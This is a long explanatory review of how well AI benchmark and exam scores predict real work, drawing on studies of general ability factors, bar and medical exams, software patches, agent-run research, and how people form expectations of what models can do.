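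If the deep explanation is right, a model that leads in mathematics, law and programming will probably also be good at work nobody has tested it on, such as organising an archive of parish records. If the contingent explanation is right, it may be no better at this than a weaker model, because no developer has trained it for that work. We can't tell which to expect from a high correlation among existing benchmarks, because people tend to write benchmarks for the same abilities that developers work to improve. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general component, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

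Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with three tests that psychologists give to patients and volunteers. One was Raven's matrices, a classic measure of human reasoning ability in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The others tested whether someone can search a set of boxes without repeating themselves, and whether they notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true value of that second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this shows only that a general score may be a poor guide to some abilities.

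### One general factor or several

Two studies compare statistical structures that could underlie the scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested six structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. In the simplest ones, either each benchmark measures a separate ability or all of them measure the same one. The structure they preferred has a general factor that affects every question, plus a smaller factor for each benchmark.

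The researchers base their case for the general factor on correlations between benchmarks, which a structure with only separate abilities can't explain. But adding the general factor to the separate abilities made almost no difference to predictions of answers the researchers had held back. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the structure would pick out the right one about 95% of the time with or without the general factor, compared with 90% for a single general ability alone. The smaller factors also may not represent the skills that the benchmarks are named after, since the more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

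The general factor rose steadily with model size. A tenfold increase in size raised it about twice as much as it raised any of the smaller factors, some of which barely changed. Training a model to follow instructions greatly raised the factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark and, less consistently, lowered the one specific to an informal reasoning benchmark. A developer can therefore improve performance in one field without improving it in others, as American schools did in Koretz's study when they prepared pupils for one test.

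Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on a leaderboard by the general factor, after allowing for differences in size, training and who had submitted them. The order was broadly similar to the published one, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The highest scores are the most likely to include luck or training aimed at the test, so first place is weaker evidence of a model's strength in other fields than a place among the best few hundred.

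The Oxford thesis reached a different view of the general factor using data from the same leaderboard. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and it rose with model size. The thesis's own analysis included size as a cause and stretched out the differences between scores near 0% and between scores near 100%. In that analysis, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The thesis concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a proxy for size. But stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the change seems to come from the stretching. The new method also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an older one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

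Whether researchers find one dominant general ability in models depends partly on how they scale the scores. The positive correlations between tests don't depend on the scaling if they are measured by rank, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the scores.

### Better than another model, or as good as a person

All of these correlations are between models. They support the conclusion that a model that is better than another at law is probably also better at medicine. People often want to conclude something else, that a model that matches lawyers on a law exam will also match lawyers at drafting a contract, or match doctors on a medical exam. The correlations are of little use for that because, as with the two lines for job skill, every model could be far below the human level in the second field even if the correlation between the fields were perfect.

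If a model has a higher capability C than a person, the formula behind Epoch's index predicts that the model will score higher on every benchmark. Real scores don't fit this prediction. Average people solve about 60% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which involve finding the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, even highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles, so the formula will be wrong about one of these benchmarks whether we place those models above or below people on a single scale.

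In August 2026, an extended version of the index addressed this problem by using four scales and including nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The scales roughly represented abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. One model could be at three different human levels across these fields. The best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above average adults but below all the other groups. On long practical tasks, they were about level with skilled non-specialists.

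The exact positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the analysis had to rely on assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. The analysis also came just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the leading models may now be higher on some scales. But the case against a single scale depends only on the opposite orders on the puzzles and the science questions.

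Even within one field, the human level on a benchmark can be misleading. On the scale for scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 was above every human group, including specialists, but this doesn't mean that the models of 2023 were better scientists than people with doctorates. On one chemistry benchmark, chemists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model 81%, probably because the questions cover the whole of chemistry and each chemist knows only part of it well. A chemist's score on such a test understates what she can do in her own work, so a model that beats her score has not necessarily reached her level in that work.

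The format of a test can also affect whether a model appears to match people or fall far below them. In the box-searching test, Haznitrama and colleagues gave both people and models a record of earlier moves. With that record, people scored 0.98 out of 1 on average. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a version with a picture of the boxes and a written description of the situation, but only 0.63 with the picture alone, although the description added no new information.

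The researchers also checked, with a small sample of 11 people, whether the versions that were harder for people were harder for models. For eight of the ten models, they found no such tendency or the opposite one. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

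## From passing an exam to doing the job

Many people who do well on professional exams turn out to be mediocre at the job. Yet when a model passes one and people ask whether it can do the job, they often compare it with an imaginary candidate whose good result guarantees good work. We need to know how well exams predict people's work before we can say that models fall short.

### How well tests predict people's work

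Industrial psychologists correlate people's test scores with ratings of their performance at work, and call the correlation the test's validity. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the research and put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that common methods of choosing staff predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. They compared the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023):

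| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A later update lowered the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests again, to 0.23. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.51 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will do the job better about 67% of the time. At 0.31 the figure is 60%, and at 0.23 it is 57%. For job knowledge tests, which most resemble professional exams, it is about 63%.

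Employers rarely rely on one test. When Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common hiring methods, the average fell only from 0.51 to 0.47 under their new estimates. So an employer who predicts job performance well has probably combined an exam result with other kinds of evidence.

### Why the people who failed matter

When an employer hires only people with high scores, psychologists can't observe how the others would have worked. The people they can observe all have fairly similar scores, so those scores explain little of the difference in their work. This is called restriction of range. Let r be the correlation between scores and performance among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the employer hires on the test alone, the correlation among those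 hired is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.5 among all applicants. If the employer hires the top-scoring half, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is about 0.60 times that among all applicants, and the correlation among those hired falls to 0.33. If the employer hires the top 16%, the correlation falls to 0.25, even though the test is equally good in all three cases.

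Psychologists use the same formula in reverse to estimate r from r′, and Sackett and colleagues found that earlier research had made a mistake in this step. About 80% of the studies had tested employees who were hired without using the test. Their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores, so the correlations needed little correction. If such a study finds a correlation of 0.31, the correction for an employer who hires the top half of scorers would wrongly raise it to about 0.48. Some psychologists reply that leaving out the correction makes the new estimates too low.

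Restriction of range is severe for licensing exams, because people who never pass cannot practise. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Scott, Goggin and colleagues, compared effectiveness ratings of 524 recently licensed Nevada lawyers with their first-attempt scores on the bar exam, which American lawyers must usually pass to practise. On a five-point scale, lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher were rated about 0.2 points higher by judges, about 0.1 points higher by supervisors and about the same by colleagues. The researchers concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict a lawyer's effectiveness.

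The result looks less unusual in the units of the table above. First-attempt scores alone explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.35. The lawyers also named the people who would rate them, and everyone in the study had eventually passed, both of which would tend to weaken the correlation. The study is good evidence that scores are a poor guide to which licensed lawyers are better, but it can't show how people who never passed would have performed. Nevada's Supreme Court has since approved a new version of the exam that includes supervised work with clients, according to *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025).

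These results make it less surprising when a model with a high exam score does the job badly, but they can't explain every such case. A person who scores two standard deviations above average on a test with a validity of 0.31 has only about a 4% chance of being among the worst 15% of workers. If models that outscore nearly everyone regularly do worse than most professionals, the weakness of the exam can't be the whole reason. The job may need abilities that the exam doesn't test because human candidates can be assumed to have them. Or the model may have the necessary abilities, but its users may not benefit from them.

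### Law

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Its score was 298 out of 400, and most states that use the exam require 270. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, accepted this score for the sake of argument and estimated how it compared with four groups of people:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
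|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| People who took it in July | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| People taking it for the first time | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 to 48 | 69 | 15 |

Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, so it is much easier to be in the top 10% of that group. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so Martínez had to estimate the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The 15th percentile for essays is probably too low, because he represented people who passed by removing everyone with an essay score below 135, which is half of 270. Someone with a weaker essay score can still pass by doing well on the multiple-choice part.

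The essay score is uncertain. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had neither the official marking scheme nor an examiner's training, and at first they knew that GPT-4 had written them. Martínez calculated that if the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers on the essays but would still have passed the exam.

None of these percentiles measures legal work. Martínez argued that the essays are closer to what lawyers do than the multiple-choice questions are, so GPT-4's weak essays should count for more. The Nevada results don't support this, because scores on the subject essays explained no more than 2% of the variation in any group's ratings, while multiple-choice scores explained up to 10%.

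The exam predicts job performance too weakly to show whether GPT-4 was better or worse than a typical lawyer. The job may also need abilities that examiners take for granted. The exam covers general legal principles and not the law of any particular state, so new lawyers have to learn local law after passing. Employers expect them to do this because they have already learned a great deal of law in a few years. GPT-4's answers drew on a huge body of training text, so they are no evidence that it could learn a firm's practices in its first months there. Newer models do better on law exams, but their scores don't show whether they could do this either.

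### Medicine

The evidence about work is better for medical exams, because researchers have run randomised trials. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems that someone might have at home, from a set of ten that included a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge.

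When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. People with a model were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

Right answers were lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below 94.9%, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the person never mentioned any more symptoms. Second, many people failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these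 were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing among the suggestions at random.

Most of this gap comes from how person and model worked together, but part of it may come from a skill the models lacked. A doctor knows that patients leave things out, and asks about them. An exam question doesn't test this skill because it already includes the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the same conditions and found that models could score over 80% on them even when fewer than 20% of the people using those models succeeded. Cues in the answer options can also raise those exam scores. The trial had no group that consulted doctors by text message, so we can't tell how much of the loss a doctor would have avoided.

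A smaller gap appeared even without users. When given the full description, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. The three doctors who wrote the cases had all agreed on the answers, so medical knowledge alone was evidently not enough to judge how urgent a case was.

Professionals might use a model better than patients do. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training and do much of the work of family doctors, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were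 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The model raised a red alert when it judged something in the notes wrong or harmful. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of these alerts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. However, the trial can't show that better use of the advice would have cured more patients, because treatment rarely failed in either group and recovery depends on much besides the consultation. The model did improve what clinicians controlled most directly, their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, which experts were more likely to rate as appropriate.

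*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports another trial, in which 77.5% of medical students' top-ranked diagnoses were correct when they had a language model, compared with 32.4% without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Only 68 students took part, and naming the disease in a prepared case is closer to an exam than to running a clinic. But the result suggests that some people can benefit from a model's knowledge. Medical students can describe the relevant features of a case and recognise a plausible diagnosis, which many patients can't.

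### Software

The same piece of software can be judged by automated tests and by the people who would have to maintain it. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs described earlier, uses automated tests instead. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

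The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had accepted years before. This time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some didn't fix the bug or broke other parts of the program.

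Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches too, so passing the tests is an imperfect guide to acceptance even for people. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, because the people had usually revised their patches after comments from maintainers, while the models had one attempt and no comments. OpenAI similarly notes that the bug reports in such benchmarks were written for people who would go on to discuss them at length. METR doesn't claim that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The gap might therefore be much smaller if a model got the same comments as a new programmer, but a manager who assumed that a patch was ready because it had passed the tests would often be wrong.

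### Research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job with no automated test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

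The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days writing a paper about why they had not worked.

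Some of these failures would be common among people. Many competent engineers can't produce original research, so success at the engineering isn't strong evidence of research ability. Other failures are more surprising. The agents could check how much time and money they had left, yet both used less than half of the money for the model, and one declared its paper finished seven hours early although its own automated reviewer had just rejected it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. Automated reviews had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later considered decisive, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A person who could run such complicated experiments would normally notice that she had days left to try something else. Noticing this looks like an ability that the job needs and that nobody would think to test in a human applicant.

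The agents worked almost alone, so poor teamwork can't explain much of this result. A researcher might have got a better paper by looking at the early results and telling the agent to use better data, but the experiment didn't test that.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same problems appeared. This agent misjudged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. But it did find real data, which the other agents had mostly failed to do.

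### Whether the gap is closing

Models have also completed some large pieces of real work. In an earlier experiment that Kirgis and colleagues describe, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it on its own. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. The open mathematical problems that models have solved are real work too, since mathematicians wanted the answers.

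These successes show that the gap between exam and job can narrow. They also surprised people who know the field. Before the research experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents resolved all except one. In nearly all of these cases, though, someone can check the result almost as easily as an exam answer. A user can see whether an app runs, and a program can measure how fast a model trains. We also hear about successes more often than failures. A developer who lets agents write 50 papers can announce only the one that a conference accepts.

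The software study is the only one of these that measured the same work by both standards over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 30 of the study's 95 bugs well enough to pass the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months later, fixed 63. Maintainers' acceptance also rose, but by about 10 percentage points a year less than the pass rate. The gap may therefore have been widening even as the models became more useful, but the evidence is weak. When METR left out the one model that had not been the best at its release, the difference fell to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

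Medical trials are too slow to keep up with new models. The British study appeared in February 2026 but tested models from 2024, and the Kenyan trial ended in July 2025. Newer models may be better at asking patients for missing symptoms, but we can't learn that from either trial. An answer may come sooner in research, where any unpublished paper with willing authors can serve as a new test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

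## How people guess where a model will succeed, and what predicts it better

Researchers have run trials for only a few jobs, and someone who wants to use a model this week can't wait for another trial. She will probably ask the model a few questions and guess from the answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function.

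### What people conclude from one answer

Suppose someone is deciding whether to give question x to a model f. Her belief that it will answer correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1, is b(x | f). She then sees the model's answer to another question, x′, and her belief becomes b(x | x′, f). This revised belief is the output of the human generalization function, and the change in her belief is

Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

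If the model answered x′ correctly, b(x | x′, f) is her estimate of what the first section called P(B | A, model).

Vafa and colleagues measured these beliefs in an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change respondents' beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and asked mostly about those. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

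The changes that did occur were predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model had answered x′ correctly was right 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. So people largely agree about which questions go together, and this agreement depends on more than the subject's name. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a right answer to a simple question about colours would hardly affect what people expected in chemistry, but a wrong one would lower their expectations.

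### How a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, whereas users choose questions that they think a model can answer. Vafa and colleagues therefore measure a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)), where the sum runs over all questions x.

Here t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. This share depends on the model f, because people ask different questions of a model they trust than of one they don't.

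In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second, more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably assume that it can do all of mathematics, because a person who could solve them would almost certainly know single-variable calculus too.

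Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. She gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She gives the second all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the first. If a right answer does 1 unit of good and a mistake does c units of harm, the first model is worth 100 and the second is worth 200 − 100c. The second is therefore worse only if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good.

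Vafa and colleagues tested eight models in this way, using BERT to estimate what people would believe about each. The score for a question was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the belief that it will, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They then divided the total by the highest score possible for that model. When α is 1, which represents a user who needs to be more than 50% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 did best with 0.569 and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, did worst with 0.466. When α is 99, which represents a user who needs to be 99% sure, the order reversed. GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes are costly.

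The evidence for this is weak. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b on those questions. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions, so this small difference may be chance. The score also barely improves when a model makes fewer mistakes, because it is divided by a total that shrinks as mistakes become rarer. A large model that made half as many mistakes as a small one could score lower and still do less harm. The result does suggest that people were no better at guessing where the larger models would fail. But the strongest model tested was GPT-4, from 2023, and both models and people's experience of them have changed a lot since.

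### Whether people expect models to find the same things hard

People may guess badly partly because they expect what is hard for them to be hard for a model too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and did about equally well on the ones people found easy and the ones they found hard.

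The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on individual problems, and 222 others to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-percentage-point increase in difficulty, predictions fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and more than 6 for the person. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems, which was too high, and about 65% of the hardest, which was too low.

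Some participants also saw the result of one other problem before they revised a prediction. As human projection implies, success raised their expectations more when that problem was hard, and failure lowered them more when it was easy. The researchers estimate that success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised expectations by about 13 points more than success on one that 7% fail. They estimate that failure on the easier problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than failure on the harder one.

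These participants were wrong about this model and these problems, but their rule was not foolish, because models did worse on questions that people found harder in most of the studies discussed earlier. Someone who knows nothing else about a model should probably expect this pattern, though a weaker one than among people.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people react to how human a mistake seems. They used real conversations with a parenting-advice chatbot that sometimes answers the wrong question. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but a person might make that mistake. Advice on brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Among about 900 parents and expectant parents, 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw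 strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, and the chatbot answered most questions well. Some of the extra distrust may still have been reasonable, because a strange mistake could be a sign of other problems, such as a tendency to confuse topics.

A newer experiment did not find the same effect on what people do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool trying to draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the mistakes were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were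 on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These results may not conflict. The parents saw only mistakes, and participants in the mathematics experiment saw a single result, whereas people in the diagram experiment saw ten results, roughly in order of difficulty, and could notice where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly. Their example is a calculator, which is nothing like a person but does what people expect. The diagram experiment also can't exclude a small effect. The margin of error on the difference is about 2 cents either way, so mistakes on easy diagrams could reduce bids by almost as much as two extra mistakes.

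### Whether experience corrects the guesses

Someone who uses a model every day sees many more than ten answers, but this may not correct her guesses if she judges every answer by a single scale of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux give a mathematical argument for this. Suppose she has easy tasks and hard tasks, and can give each kind to a person or an AI. If she sees the AI beat people at the hard tasks, she concludes that it has more ability and must be better at the easy tasks too, so she gives it both kinds. If she sees it do worse than people at one kind, she gives it neither, and never sees a result that could change her mind. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will therefore never settle on using it for only one kind of task, even when that would be best.

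In an experiment on this argument, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. Among participants who worked with a human-like AI called Morgan, 55% chose this policy at the end and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%.

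So most people corrected themselves with experience, even with Morgan, which could not happen if they fully projected human difficulty. Mistakenly using the AI for everything also lost people only about 1.2 right answers on every ten easy problems. The effect of the presentation is less certain, because each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier, larger sample, where the instructions didn't make clear which problems were easy, presenting the AI as a black box made people less likely to use it for everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy.

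People's experience with an AI on one task also affects what they expect of it on the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks in turn. The AI was 30% accurate at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

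Within each task, people learned in the right direction but about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 80% of the time and is as sure of this as if she had seen ten answers, eight of them right. If the next answer is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to 8/11, or 73%. At half the speed, it would fall only to about 76%.

Biswas and colleagues consider it irrational to carry beliefs about an AI's ability over from one task to another. This is right for their simulated AI, whose accuracy they set separately for each task, but too strict for real models, since a model that is better than others in one field tends to be better in other fields too. Still, people do seem to carry over too much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.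 Such misjudgments can cause problems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a model that is very good on average is hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable.

### Asking the model

A user could ask the model whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. A model's confidence therefore helps somewhat in comparing two tasks but is a poor estimate of how often it will be right. The test excluded step-by-step reasoning because a model that reasons could solve the task before giving its estimate.

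### Item response models

Item response models, such as the Rasch model described earlier, can estimate how hard a question is for language models rather than for people. Researchers give many language models the same questions and record which ones each model answers correctly. They then find the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable, so each question's difficulty is based only on which language models solved it. To predict a new language model's results, they give it some of the questions, estimate its ability, and calculate its chance of answering each remaining question correctly.

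Suppose models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 solve a certain kind of question 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. In the Rasch model, these questions have a difficulty of 1, so a new model with ability 3 should solve them about 88% of the time. This prediction doesn't depend on whether people find the questions easy. If most models miscounted the letters in a word, the question would count as hard, and the researchers would not expect the next model to get it right just because a child could.

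These predictions can be accurate for questions that other models have already answered. Hardy and colleagues reported a figure of about 95% for held-back answers, but it doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks. A question that no model has attempted has no estimated difficulty, so the best available prediction is the model's average on questions that seem similar. The user has to decide which questions those are, and she will probably judge similarity the way people usually do.

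The ADeLe Team, researchers who developed a rival method, also object that the results depend on which models the analysis includes. If nearly all the models have a particular ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability can't explain differences in their scores, so the analysis won't reveal it. A weakness that every model shares could then surprise a user.

### A general index and a model's particular strengths

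Another method starts with a general score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjusts it for what a particular model is good at. The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A forecaster can then check whether the model did better or worse than predicted on similar benchmarks.

For example, suppose a model's capability is half a unit above the difficulty of a new programming benchmark with a slope of 2. The index predicts a score of 73%. On earlier programming benchmarks, the model scored as if its capability were a quarter of a unit higher. Adding that quarter raises the prediction to 82%.

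The evidence that the index predicts results on unfamiliar tasks is strongest without this adjustment. In Ho and colleagues' test on task length, the unadjusted index accounted for 85% of the variation, though perhaps largely because it separated newer models from older ones. It is less clear how much the adjustment would add, since the pattern that set Claude models apart was weak. An adjustment also helps only if the new task resembles the old ones.

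The method predicts average scores, not success on a particular question, and it needs other models' scores to estimate a benchmark's difficulty. The ADeLe Team add that a single number has limited power to predict or explain results, and that its scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added. Both criticisms matter more to someone with an unusual task than to someone who only wants to know which of two models is generally better.

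### Rating what a task demands

The ADeLe method (short for annotated demand levels) rates what a question demands of whoever answers it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe its 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. For example, a story about a girl who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

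To profile a model, researchers take these steps:

1. A language model uses the written scales to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks.
2. The model they want to profile answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot how often it succeeds at each level of demand, and summarise the curve as a level of ability.
4. They train a simple statistical program to predict the model's success on a question from the question's ratings. The program also takes into account how easy the answer is to guess.

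To predict how a model will do on a new task, we need only the ratings. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, because it has only level 2 of the second ability and the question demands level 4. A general score might have hidden this weakness, because the model's strength in the third ability would raise the score. In practice, the trained program predicts better than this direct comparison.

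The ADeLe Team report results for 15 models. Given one question that a model gets right and one that it gets wrong, the program gives the first a higher chance of success about 82% of the time, on average, when it has trained on other questions from the same tasks. For tasks it has not trained on, the figure is 80%, ranging from 73% to 85% across models. Guessing would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues found that programs working from the text of the questions did worse, especially on new tasks.

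An accuracy of 80% means the program ranks about one such pair in five the wrong way round. The figure measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether a model succeeds 90% of the time on questions where the program predicts 90%. The unfamiliar tasks still came from benchmarks, so they are more like exam questions than a week of an analyst's work. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, and the ADeLe Team accept that the method needs a new version for the more powerful models and agents released since.

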